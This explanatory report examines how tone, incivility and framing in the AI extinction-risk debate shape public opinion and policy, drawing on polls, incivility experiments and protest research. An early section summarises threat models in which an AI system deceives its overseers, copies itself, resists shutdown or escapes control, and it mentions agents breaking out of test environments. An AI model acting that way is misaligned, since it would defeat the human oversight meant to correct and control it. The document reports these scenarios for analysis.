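# How tone, civility and framing in the AI risk debate affect public opinion and policy

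## Who is arguing about AI risk, and what do tone, civility and framing mean?

Researchers, company executives, journalists and politicians disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. They also disagree about whether people who see a danger should sound alarmed, whether their opponents deserve courtesy or ridicule, and whether to talk about extinction or the harm AI already does.

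Much of this second dispute depends on guesses about effects. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun called executives' talk of AI killing everyone "incredibly destructive for everybody", including a frightened public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI developers, the same companies the warnings are about, wealthier and more powerful. Both are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can support or weaken them.

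### The claim of existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or that people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Surveys usually word it as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses the same wording.

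People who fear this outcome see several ways it could happen, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described for a general audience. Someone might use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple vital infrastructure. A system with enough autonomy might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Or AI might start improving AI faster than people can follow, until the resulting systems are too capable for their makers to control. Safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI under control, mostly take these possibilities seriously.

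Prominent scientists and leaders of AI companies now warn publicly about the danger of AI. In 2023, many prominent scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that development.

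Two months later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was much blunter. He wrote in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was joining its board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

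None of this amounts to a consensus. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the September warning. Estimates of the risk also depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range.

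The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Its *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports "a very different story" from a fixation on extinction. The results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name something else as the biggest worry.

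The numbers also mean different things to people inside and outside AI laboratories. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker say there was a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

### Three kinds of critic

Critics, meaning people who reject or play down existential risk from AI, do so for reasons that have little to do with one another.

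Some find the extinction scenarios implausible. The best-known example is LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Asked about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, LeCun told Forlini that the environments were badly designed and the incidents "totally preventable". He gave fuller reasons in Seoul in October, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that progress comes gradually and across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He also said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly repeats what people already know. In his view, developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. His exception for software is a large one,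 because AI that improves AI would be doing software work. This disagreement is about facts, so new facts could in principle shift it.

Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes now or will cause soon. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), calls the extinction claims overblown and describes what is happening as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to bind it. Someone could accept a small chance of extinction and still object that talking about it distracts from present harms.

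A third group opposes regulation, or at least any slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Donald Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development out of concern that China would gain an advantage. People can object to a slowdown on these grounds however likely they think AI is to cause serious harm.

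Critics often combine these positions. LeCun doubts the danger and also opposes a slowdown. Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy and that constant attention to it has made AI's actual harms worse. Critics who resist the extinction warnings can also want opposite things from government. Gebru objects that AI companies are escaping the law, while Trump objects to holding them back. So no single message will suit all critics, and a study that averages their responses together may hide whatever effect a message has.

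### Tone, incivility and framing

Tone is the emotion and attitude a speaker conveys, as distinct from the claim made. Incivility means insulting, mocking or showing contempt for people in an argument, or attacking their motives. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. This invented example is calm, civil and framed around extinction: "Congress should require safety tests for new AI models, because a model that escapes human control could kill everyone." A speaker could change its tone, its civility or its framing.

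- A different tone: "I lie awake over this. Congress should require safety tests for new AI models, because a model that escapes human control could kill everyone."
- Added incivility: "Congress should require safety tests for new AI models, because a model that escapes human control could kill everyone, and the senators who disagree are in the industry's pay."
- A different frame: "Congress should require safety tests for new AI models, because an untested model could help criminals empty people's bank accounts."

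All the versions make the same demand. The frightened version contains no insults, the insulting version is calm, and the version about fraud is as calm and polite as the original. Tone and civility are harder to separate in ordinary speech, because an insult usually carries some contempt or anger. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of incivility therefore has to take care to keep the emotional tone constant.

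People in the debate often conflate tone, civility and framing. In September 2026 several members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI called the "doomsday" talk of some professionals inadvisable, according to 环球网's *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (2026). They could have been objecting to an alarmed tone, the extinction frame, or both, and each reading would call for a different correction. Ball is more specific, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument concerns framing, not probabilities, because the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate.

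Sociologists use the word framing more broadly. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) treat frames as schemas of interpretation, the mental templates people use to make sense of the world and decide how to act. They interviewed AI professionals, analysed millions of news articles and social media posts, and identified the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up as one of the main contests between frames. A few lines of text in a survey can change emphasis but will rarely replace such a template, so a weak effect from a change of emphasis does not show that frames in this broader sense are unimportant.

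Incivility also has competing definitions. *Unpacking the complexity of online incivility*, by Li, Song and colleagues, uses a common one, an "unnecessarily disrespectful tone" towards a forum, its participants or its topics. The paper also cites research in which people were more likely to call a message uncivil when it attacked a person than when it attacked a policy.

The AI debate contains many personal attacks. LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded". The title of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, gives the other camp a hostile label. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that those issuing warnings are sincere, but calls them "ideologues" and their intellectual community, the Rationalists, "essentially a cult".

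Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, distinguished impoliteness, which is a breach of etiquette, from incivility, which is disrespect for the collective traditions of democracy. Papacharissi argued that incivility damages democratic debate, but that heated, rude argument may even serve democracy by letting people disagree openly.

Two coders applied the distinction to 268 messages from ten political newsgroups, an early kind of internet forum. They marked a message impolite if it contained, for example, name-calling, an accusation of lying, vulgarity or sarcasm. They marked it uncivil if the writer threatened democracy, threatened other people's rights or stereotyped a social group. They found 59 impolite messages (22%) and 38 uncivil ones (14.2%). In total, 80 messages were impolite, uncivil or both, so only 17 were both, and 42 of the 59 impolite messages were not uncivil. The sample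 is small and old, but the coders agreed closely, so the distinction can be applied in practice.

By that standard, "deluded" is impolite but not uncivil. Group labels are harder to classify. Papacharissi's coders counted even a mild political label as a stereotype if the writer used it to tie a person to a group. "Doomer", a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, would therefore probably count as uncivil when used against an opponent, and "cult" might too. Li and colleagues use a broader definition of incivility that includes name-calling and vulgarity, which Papacharissi classes as impoliteness. A finding about "incivility" may therefore apply only to impoliteness, depending on what the researchers showed their participants.

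### From speech to policy

Suppose a safety researcher publishes an angry article calling for compulsory tests of AI models. For the article to lead to a law by changing public opinion, people first have to notice it. Some of them then have to change a belief, perhaps about how likely AI is to escape control. The new belief has to lead them to support a measure. The issue also has to become salient, meaning that people think about it when they judge politicians or vote. Finally, officials have to act.

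The article's effect can shrink at each step from belief to policy preference to vote. If 1,000 people read it, 100 of them might come to think the risk serious, 40 of those might come to favour compulsory tests, and four might change their vote over it. The article would then have moved belief by ten percentage points and votes by 0.4 points. A researcher would report a large effect if they measured only belief, but would probably detect nothing if they measured only votes.

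An effect can also reverse from one step to the next. For example, an insult might attract attention at first but then make some people less willing to read on. *Measuring Offensive Speech in Online Political Discourse* (2017) cites evidence that more uncivil political speech attracts more public attention. In a Japanese experiment, *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024), participants who opposed the cabinet at the time were less willing to read views unlike their own when the comment they saw was uncivil rather than civil. Other participants showed no such tendency, so the result is narrow.

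People can believe a problem is real and still not support a measure to address it if they distrust whoever would carry it out. Karpf wants the AI industry slowed down but does not expect sensible regulation from the Trump administration, and prefers to fight data centre construction.

Support may not, in turn, change policy. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep it under human control. Few thought either major party was better at handling the issue, so worried voters have no obvious way to vote on it. Officials can also resist public opinion. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and he had still pushed back against a slowdown.

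Some speech about AI risk is addressed to policymakers rather than the public. Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders was convening fellow senators for a briefing on AI's dangers, and a warning that doesn't move most voters might still persuade a few people at such a briefing. A warning might also reach people its author never meant to address. Marcus complains that whenever "Doomers" cry that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists invest billions more, though he offers this as his own interpretation, not as a tested result.

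Different kinds of study cover different parts of this path. In a randomised survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant one version of a message and then ask everyone the same questions, so a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the message. A poll records what people think at one moment and cannot separate the effect of a message from the effects of other recent events, or from people's habit of reading what they already agree with. However, experiments usually measure beliefs and support within minutes of reading, and seldom follow participants long enough to see how they vote.

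## Does incivility change what readers believe about a technology's risks?

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *The “Nasty Effect”*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) showed a representative sample of the US population the same blog post on the subject, followed by either polite or rude comments. They wanted to know how rudeness affects "lurkers", people who read online arguments without joining in. They chose nanotechnology because few people understood it, so they could study opinions as they formed.

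According to Live Science's *Trolls' Online Comments Skew Perception of Science*, the post came from a Canadian newspaper and neutrally described the risks and benefits of one use of nanotechnology. The polite and rude comments made the same arguments, but a rude one might call anyone who missed the technology's benefits "an idiot". Participants then answered questions about the risks and benefits.

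The rude comments polarised readers' views of nanotechnology's risks. They widened the gap between more and less religious readers, and between readers who already supported the technology more and those who supported it less.

Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* gives figures for participants who had already said they were wary of the technology. After polite comments, nearly 43% of them saw low risks and 46% saw high risks. After rude comments, 32% saw low risks and 52% saw high risks. The gap therefore grew from about 3 percentage points to 20. Most of that change came from the low-risk answer, which fell 11 points while the high-risk answer rose 6. The share who gave neither answer must have risen by the other 5 points.

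That is a large effect for a few lines of comment, but it is a shift in one direction within one group. Brossard called it "a polarization effect", which is right if supporters of nanotechnology did not change their views or became less worried, since either would widen the gap between the two groups. If the "idiot" comment is typical, insults aimed at doubters left them more worried than civil comments did.

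Live Science reported a sample of 1,183 people, while Scientific American reported 2,338. The wary readers were only part of the sample, so the percentages above are based on fewer people than either figure.

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *Incorporating Science Communication Research into the University Classroom*, credit the experiment with affecting the comment policies of online science publications such as *Popular Science*. But the experiment used only one blog post about one technology, which is a narrow basis for changing those policies.

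### Replications and reviews

Researchers at the University of Zurich repeated the experiment with 162 people for *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020). They randomly assigned each person to either nanotechnology or nuclear power and accounted for the strength of the person's existing attitude. They found a nasty effect for nuclear power, which depended on the reader's existing attitude, but none for nanotechnology.

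The failure to reproduce the original result with nanotechnology is only weak evidence against it, because the study was so small. If the Zurich researchers divided people evenly, about 40 saw each version of the comments for each technology. In groups of that size, chance often produces a gap of 11 percentage points, the same size as the drop in the share of wary Americans who gave the low-risk answer. The researchers could easily have missed a real effect that large.

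The nuclear result deserves caution for a related reason. A study that tests several combinations of technology and attitude in a small sample has a fair chance of finding an apparent effect where none exists. Detecting an effect for one technology but not the other also doesn't establish that the effect differs between them.

There is much more evidence on trust. In *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation*, Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg (2022) pooled 35 experimental studies and found that incivility lowered political trust by 0.19 standard deviations (Hedges' g). This means that the average person who saw the civil version reported more trust than about 58% of those who saw the uncivil one, compared with 50% if incivility had no effect.

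The true effect may be smaller still, because Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg found some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish clear results and leave out null ones. Incivility lowered trust more when people saw it on video than in other media, and more in American studies than in European ones. Its average effect on political participation was close to zero.

There is good evidence that incivility slightly reduces trust, but the claim that it changes beliefs about a technology's risks depends much more heavily on the nanotechnology experiment.

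### How an insult might change a belief

Insults could change a reader's view of a risk in several ways, and not all of them would produce the division that Anderson and colleagues found.

Readers might use insults to work out which group a view belongs to. Someone who knows nothing about nanomaterials can still side with the commenters who seem to be their sort of people. Anderson and colleagues similarly proposed that readers who find comments hostile may judge the issue by values they already hold instead of by the information in front of them. The split by religiosity is consistent with this, since a person's faith has no bearing on whether a nanomaterial is toxic.

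*Polarized Populists*, an experiment on American campaign messages, offers some support. People who saw harsh attacks on a politician's character became more hostile towards the opposing party than people who saw positive messages. But the attacks were critical as well as rude, so polite criticism would have been a better comparison. The experiment also measured feelings about Democrats and Republicans rather than beliefs about risk. And the attacks did not put everyone off, because people with populist attitudes tended to find negative messages more amusing and fairer.

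An insult might also lower trust in whoever delivers it, and the evidence for this is more direct. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, had participants watch an online scientific debate, varying whether one speaker used neutral or aggressive language and whether he was introduced as a scientist or a lobbyist. Participants trusted the aggressive speaker less and found his information less credible. They also trusted him less when they thought he was a lobbyist, but they did not find his information less credible.

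Another study, described in SciCommBites' *Scientists behaving badly*, found that tone had no such effect. People trusted scientists less after reading stories about scientists disagreeing than after stories about them agreeing, whether the disagreement was civil or acrimonious.

These two findings can both be true. König and Jucks asked about the man who had been aggressive, while the other researchers asked about trust in scientists in general. Someone can think worse of a rude scientist without thinking worse of the profession. Among safety researchers, rudeness would then mostly hurt the person who was rude, while public disagreement between experts would hurt them all.

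Lost trust does not explain the nasty effect very well, though. If readers had discounted the rude commenters, only the blog post would have been left to influence them, and it was balanced and the same for everyone. The views of nanotechnology's supporters and doubters would then have had no obvious reason to diverge.

Distraction is another possible explanation, because a reader thinking about an insult may take in less of the argument. König and Jucks's participants felt they had learned less when the speaker was aggressive, but they may also have been reluctant to credit a man they disliked with teaching them anything. A quiz on the content of the debate would have tested attention better than asking people how much they thought they had learned.

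The remaining possibility is that insults provoke people into arguing back, at least in their own heads. This would explain the division among readers, because a doubter who sees doubters called idiots would think of more reasons to doubt. So far, there is more evidence that insults provoke readers than that they make readers argue back. *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (2024), a survey experiment with news comments, found that uncivil comments made readers more angry and anxious. Incivility alone provoked more anger than incivility combined with disagreement, which the researchers had not expected from earlier work.

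Santagiustina and Cruciani (2026), in *The geometry of online conversations and the causal antecedents of conflictual discourse*, also cite Kim and Kim (2019), who found that uncivil disagreement increases polarisation through negative emotion. This extends the explanation, but to complete it, researchers would have to ask readers to write down their thoughts and then count the counterarguments.

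### How hostility spreads in online threads

How much incivility matters depends on how many insults people come across. Santagiustina and Cruciani studied how hostile language spreads in 2,375 posts from 62 discussions of climate change on 4forums.com, a now-closed political debate forum. A language model scored each reply on whether it was respectful or attacking, whether it agreed with the post it answered, and whether it was factual or emotional.

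Replies tended to match the tone of the post they answered. When a post was one point more respectful, the replies to it were on average 0.31 points more respectful. Replies also tended to match the tone of earlier replies to the same post, but less strongly. If the first reply to a discussion's opening post disagreed with it, the replies further down that branch also disagreed more.

Longer gaps between posts also went with more respectful replies, but the association is tiny, at 0.00019 points per hour, so it gives little support to the advice to cool off before answering. At that rate, a gap of about 67 days would go with the same increase in respect as one post that was a single point more respectful.

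On this forum, disagreeing replies were more likely to be attacking, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). But disagreement had almost no relation to whether a reply was emotional or factual, with a correlation of 0.02.

Nobody assigned these posts at random, despite the word "causal" in the title. Two hostile people who keep replying to each other would produce the same pattern without either influencing the other, and Santagiustina and Cruciani could not control for the characteristics of individual users. The language model's input also included the earlier post when it scored each reply, so a hostile post may have biased the score of a fairly neutral reply.

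They used a language model because human annotators had often placed the same message at opposite ends of the scale, one judging it respectful and another an attack. That fits the premise of Vargiu and Garzia's *Incivility Does Not Exist* that incivility is a perception that depends on the person and the context, rather than a fixed property of certain words, so an author who has removed every insult can still strike some readers as rude.

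Even civil posts often attract uncivil replies. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.44 million posts from 50 Reddit communities between 2021 and 2023, and almost 12.9 million comments on them. It counted a text as toxic if an automated classifier scored it above a threshold for things like insults, profanity and personal attacks. Only 8% of posts were toxic, but 53% attracted at least one toxic comment. From its figures, about three-quarters of toxic posts and half of non-toxic posts attracted one.

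Toxic replies correlated more strongly with how controversial a post was (0.48) than with how toxic the post itself was (0.26). But Seckin and colleagues found that people argue about some subjects, including student loans, marijuana, climate change and AI, without much abuse. This was not true of abortion, the January 6 riot or gender issues.

Controversial posts with a larger share of questions tended to get less toxic replies (a correlation of −0.44), as did those with more hedging words such as "perhaps" (−0.16). Expressing thanks was barely correlated with toxicity (−0.06) and appeared in only 3% of the posts.

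The correlation for "name-calling" was 0.36 in the other direction, but Seckin and colleagues measured name-calling by the share of proper nouns in a post, which includes "Kamala Harris" but not "idiot". So they found that controversial posts that name more people, places or organisations draw more toxic replies. They suggest that naming a political figure may signal a direct confrontation. If so, an article about "OpenAI" or "Yann LeCun" could attract more abuse than an equally blunt article about "AI developers" or "critics".

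These correlations do not show how rewriting a post would change the replies. Seckin and colleagues compare a post calling opponents of gun control "psychopathic unamerican scum", which scored higher than 95% of posts for toxic replies, with a question about which gun laws could satisfy both sides, which scored higher than 30%. The second post is more polite, but it also makes a different and much milder point. A fair test would compare civil and uncivil versions of the same demand for gun control. Even a clear effect on replies would not show what most readers, who don't reply, came to believe.

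### From nanotechnology to AI

The experiments on nanotechnology and nuclear power did not involve AI, so applying them to insults in the AI risk debate takes some guesswork. The most obvious difference from nanotechnology is that AI is more familiar. Anderson and colleagues reasoned that knowing an issue well might weaken the effect of incivility. By October 2026 most Americans already had a view on the pace of AI, which would point to a weaker effect. The Zurich result hints at the opposite, since rudeness mattered only for nuclear power, the more familiar and more disputed of the two technologies tested.

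The hypothesis and the small experiment suggest opposite conclusions, and neither should count for much. In any case, people know AI mainly as a product. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have considered whether a future system could escape human control, and on that question may be as easily swayed as the readers of the nanotechnology post.

AI is also less tied to political identity than climate change is. Readers can infer from an insult which group holds a view only if they know the groups. Few Americans see either major party as better at handling AI, "doomer" means little to people who don't know the group it refers to, and the critics do not form a single camp. If insults divide readers mainly by signaling group membership, incivility should divide the public less over AI than over climate change, at least until the parties take clear sides.

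The speakers also differ, because the insults in the nanotechnology experiment came from commenters, whereas prominent scientists and executives in the AI debate insult each other by name. The debate in König and Jucks's experiment is a closer comparison. Going by their result, LeCun calling Amodei "completely deluded" should make LeCun somewhat less credible to viewers who have no prior opinion of either man. Viewers who already admire LeCun might react differently, but the experiment can't show how because it introduced its speaker only as a scientist or a lobbyist.

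Scientific American pointed out that the writer of the nanotechnology post was absent from the comments, and that a thread might affect readers differently if the writer were there responding to people's tone as well as their questions. The same may be true when a safety researcher answers critics under their own article.

The hardest difference to handle is that arguments about AI often include accusations. Researchers could delete "you're an idiot" from a comment on nanotechnology without changing its point. But some people who warn about AI believe that particular companies are knowingly endangering everyone. Even if they say so calmly and without contempt, employees of those companies may hear an attack on their motives. Removing the accusation would make the message more civil, but it would also change the claim.

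An experiment on AI could avoid part of this problem by keeping the accusation the same and varying only the contempt. Participants could read an exchange between a safety researcher and a critic in which the researcher, the critic, both or neither added insults. The experimenters would then ask participants how likely they thought humans were to lose control of AI and whom they trusted, test what they remembered of the arguments, and ask again a month later. Comparing the four versions would show whether an insult hurts the person who uses it, the person it is aimed at, or both.

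## When does anger help a cause, and when does it hurt?

The experiments on insults are a poor guide to the effects of anger, because a speaker can be angry without insulting anyone. The effects also depend on who becomes angry. An angry article might leave its readers unmoved or turn them against its author, while a calm account of what a company did might make them angry at the company.

### Anger and fear

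Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but angry and frightened people interpret situations differently, according to the review *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006). Angry people feel certain about what happened and why, hold another person responsible, and believe they can still do something about it. Frightened people feel uncertain and less in control.

Suppose two people read that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment. One concludes that nobody really understands these systems, and is frightened. The other concludes that executives skipped the safety checks to beat a rival, and is angry because there is someone to blame.

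Fear also tends to make people cautious, while anger makes them want to change the situation and "move against" whoever or whatever is in the way. Anger also affects how people judge unrelated matters. In experiments that Lerner and Tiedens describe, angry participants punished defendants in fictional court cases more harshly, although the defendants had nothing to do with what had angered them.

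In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) tested how fear and anger affect judgements of risk. They measured how prone people were to each emotion, then asked them to estimate their chances, compared with other people's, of events such as having a heart attack at 50 or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people were optimistic, with estimates closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Angry people were also more willing to gamble when choosing how to respond to an imaginary disease outbreak. The difference in optimism appeared again when Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger in participants.

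*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three of the four studies with 780 Americans. It confirmed the pattern for optimism overall, for positive events, and for ambiguous events, meaning those whose likelihood and controllability are unclear, but not for negative events or willingness to gamble. Losing control of AI would be both negative and ambiguous, so the results conflict on whether the pattern applies to it. The replication left out the fourth study, which induced the emotions, so it can't show whether anger makes people optimistic or optimists get angry more easily.

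An experiment on terrorism is closer to the AI debate, because it concerned a public danger with people to blame. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, induced fear or anger in members of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. Fear raised their estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. People who were already afraid or angry differed in the same way. Angry people also backed tougher government policies than frightened people did, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

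Anger could be awkward for someone campaigning about AI, because an angry audience might demand stronger action against AI companies while believing it is in less danger from their products.

The finding may not transfer so neatly to AI risk, though. Lerner and Tiedens stress that angry people are optimistic about themselves, not about the world. In one experiment, angry participants expected more traffic jams in Boston than sad participants did. Lerner and Tiedens suspect that the angry participants also thought themselves better at getting around the jams, but the experiment didn't measure this. Nobody could avoid human extinction the way a driver can avoid a traffic jam, so this kind of optimism may apply less to AI risk.

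Anger can also make some arguments more persuasive. In another experiment, participants read a case for raising a city's sales tax. Angry participants were most convinced by arguments about infuriating consequences, such as traffic delays, and sad participants by arguments about sad ones, such as the suffering of infants with special needs. An audience already angry at technology companies may therefore be receptive to a story about their recklessness. But angry people tend to pay less attention to an argument's quality and more to superficial cues, so a campaigner who wins them over this way could lose them to another angry speaker with a worse argument.

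### The activist's dilemma

Most of the evidence on anger in public campaigning concerns what protesters do rather than their tone. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, defined as actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property.

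In six studies by Feinberg and colleagues, participants supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less. Feinberg's team attributed the drop in support to participants seeing the extreme actions as immoral, which made them feel less emotionally connected to the movement and so identify with it less.

Disruptive protests also lost support among people likely to sympathise with the cause. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who had caused a traffic jam by blocking Trump supporters on their way to a campaign event.

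Feinberg and colleagues surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to use extreme tactics. These activists thought such tactics would increase popular support. It was a small pilot survey, so the exact share means little, but it suggests that some activists expect extreme tactics to bring both attention and popularity, rather than knowingly giving up one for the other.

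The dilemma in the title is that the actions that lose support also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions. James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments leave out the added awareness, because every participant reads about a protest, whether it is moderate or extreme. In real life, he argues, far more people hear about extreme protests, so they could do more good in total even if they do less good per person.

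The objection works only if the extreme protest gains more supporters than it loses. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a peaceful march and it wins over 2% of them, or 200 people. If a million people hear about a blockade and it wins over 0.1%, it gains 1,000 supporters. But if the blockade drives away 0.1% instead, it loses 1,000, and every extra news report makes the loss bigger. A finding that people like a blockade less than a march is compatible with both cases. To tell which is true, researchers need to compare people who read about the blockade with people who read about no protest.

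Attention also helps a cause less when people know about the problem. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a blockade that mainly raises awareness would help less now than it might have in 2023.

### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

A protest that makes one group unpopular may still help another in the same movement. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might discredit the moderates by association or make them look reasonable by comparison.

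*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants first read about one group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, but described the moderate group the same way to everyone.

The first experiment was about animal rights. In the radical version, the first group blocked traffic, poured animals' blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers or meat producers. In the moderate version, it held marches and teach-ins. The second experiment was about climate change, and its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

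| Average support | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| First group, animal rights | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Moderate group, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Moderate group, climate | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The two experiments used different scales, but the moderate group gained about 0.14 standard deviations of support in each. This means the average person who had read about the radicals supported the moderates more strongly than about 56% of people who had not read about them did. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost roughly four times as much support as the moderates gained. A movement then benefits overall only if the moderates' support matters much more to it than the radicals' support, perhaps because the moderates negotiate with legislators.

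The radicals' demands made much less difference than their tactics. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the radical group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, while others read that it wanted to phase fossil fuels out of cars and heating over 15 years. The more drastic demand had no detectable effect on any measure of how people saw the moderate group. This counts against the argument that someone in the AI debate should demand a permanent ban so that a temporary pause sounds moderate. The experiments did not test angry language, and it is unclear whether listeners would treat a furious speech as a tactic or as part of the demand.

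Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured the moderates, because participants read about both groups in quick succession and could easily see the contrast. After a longer gap, people might remember the radicals only vaguely and blame the moderates for their behaviour. Opponents can also encourage this confusion by treating the two groups as one.

Results from other experiments are less consistent. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, studied protests over sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and over fracking in the United States (455 participants). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British study, but lowered support for the radicals in the American one.

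These experiments had mixed results on whether extreme protest harms the cause as well as the protesters. Feinberg and colleagues found that it usually did, but Simpson and colleagues found no such harm when they asked about climate policy or eating less meat. Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* reports two further studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which blockades turned people against the activists but not detectably against climate action.

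One possible explanation is that people have mostly made up their minds about climate change. According to the Stanford account, extreme protest is unlikely to change public opinion on a cause that people have long debated in moral terms. Another possible explanation is that Simpson and colleagues' participants had also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that the cause has respectable supporters. If either explanation is right, AI campaigners should be more careful than climate campaigners. Many people have only recently begun to think about losing control of AI, and a blockade could be among the first things they hear about the people who fear it.

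### When anger is justified

A campaigner might accept all of this and stay angry, because whether anger works and whether it is warranted are separate questions. If a company knowingly releases a dangerous product and people are hurt, anger is warranted even if it makes the company less willing to listen. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan has defended this position. On this view, telling campaigners that their anger isn't helping may be sound advice, but it does not answer their complaint about what the company did.

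The argument only works if there is a wrong to be angry about, and people in the AI debate disagree about whether there is one. Nobody has yet died in the kind of AI catastrophe safety researchers fear, but exposing people to a serious risk without their consent can wrong them even if the harm never comes. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road. If AI companies are running a 10% risk of killing everyone, anger at them is clearly fitting. If LeCun is right that the scenario is science fiction, that reason for anger disappears, though there may be others. So people who are angry about the risk still have to show how big it is.

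The textbook chapter *Productive Discourse Is Responsible, Not Necessarily Polite* defends anger by arguing that people in power have long used demands for civility against protesters. Its main example is ACT UP, an American group formed in 1987 to press for a faster response to AIDS. Its members disrupted a mass at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York, scattered the ashes of people who had died of AIDS on the White House lawn, and wrapped a senator's house in a giant condom. In 1989 *The New York Times* dismissed the cathedral protest as "hysterics" and called it a reason to reject the protesters' ideas. The chapter credits ACT UP with drawing national attention to a disease that politicians had largely ignored.

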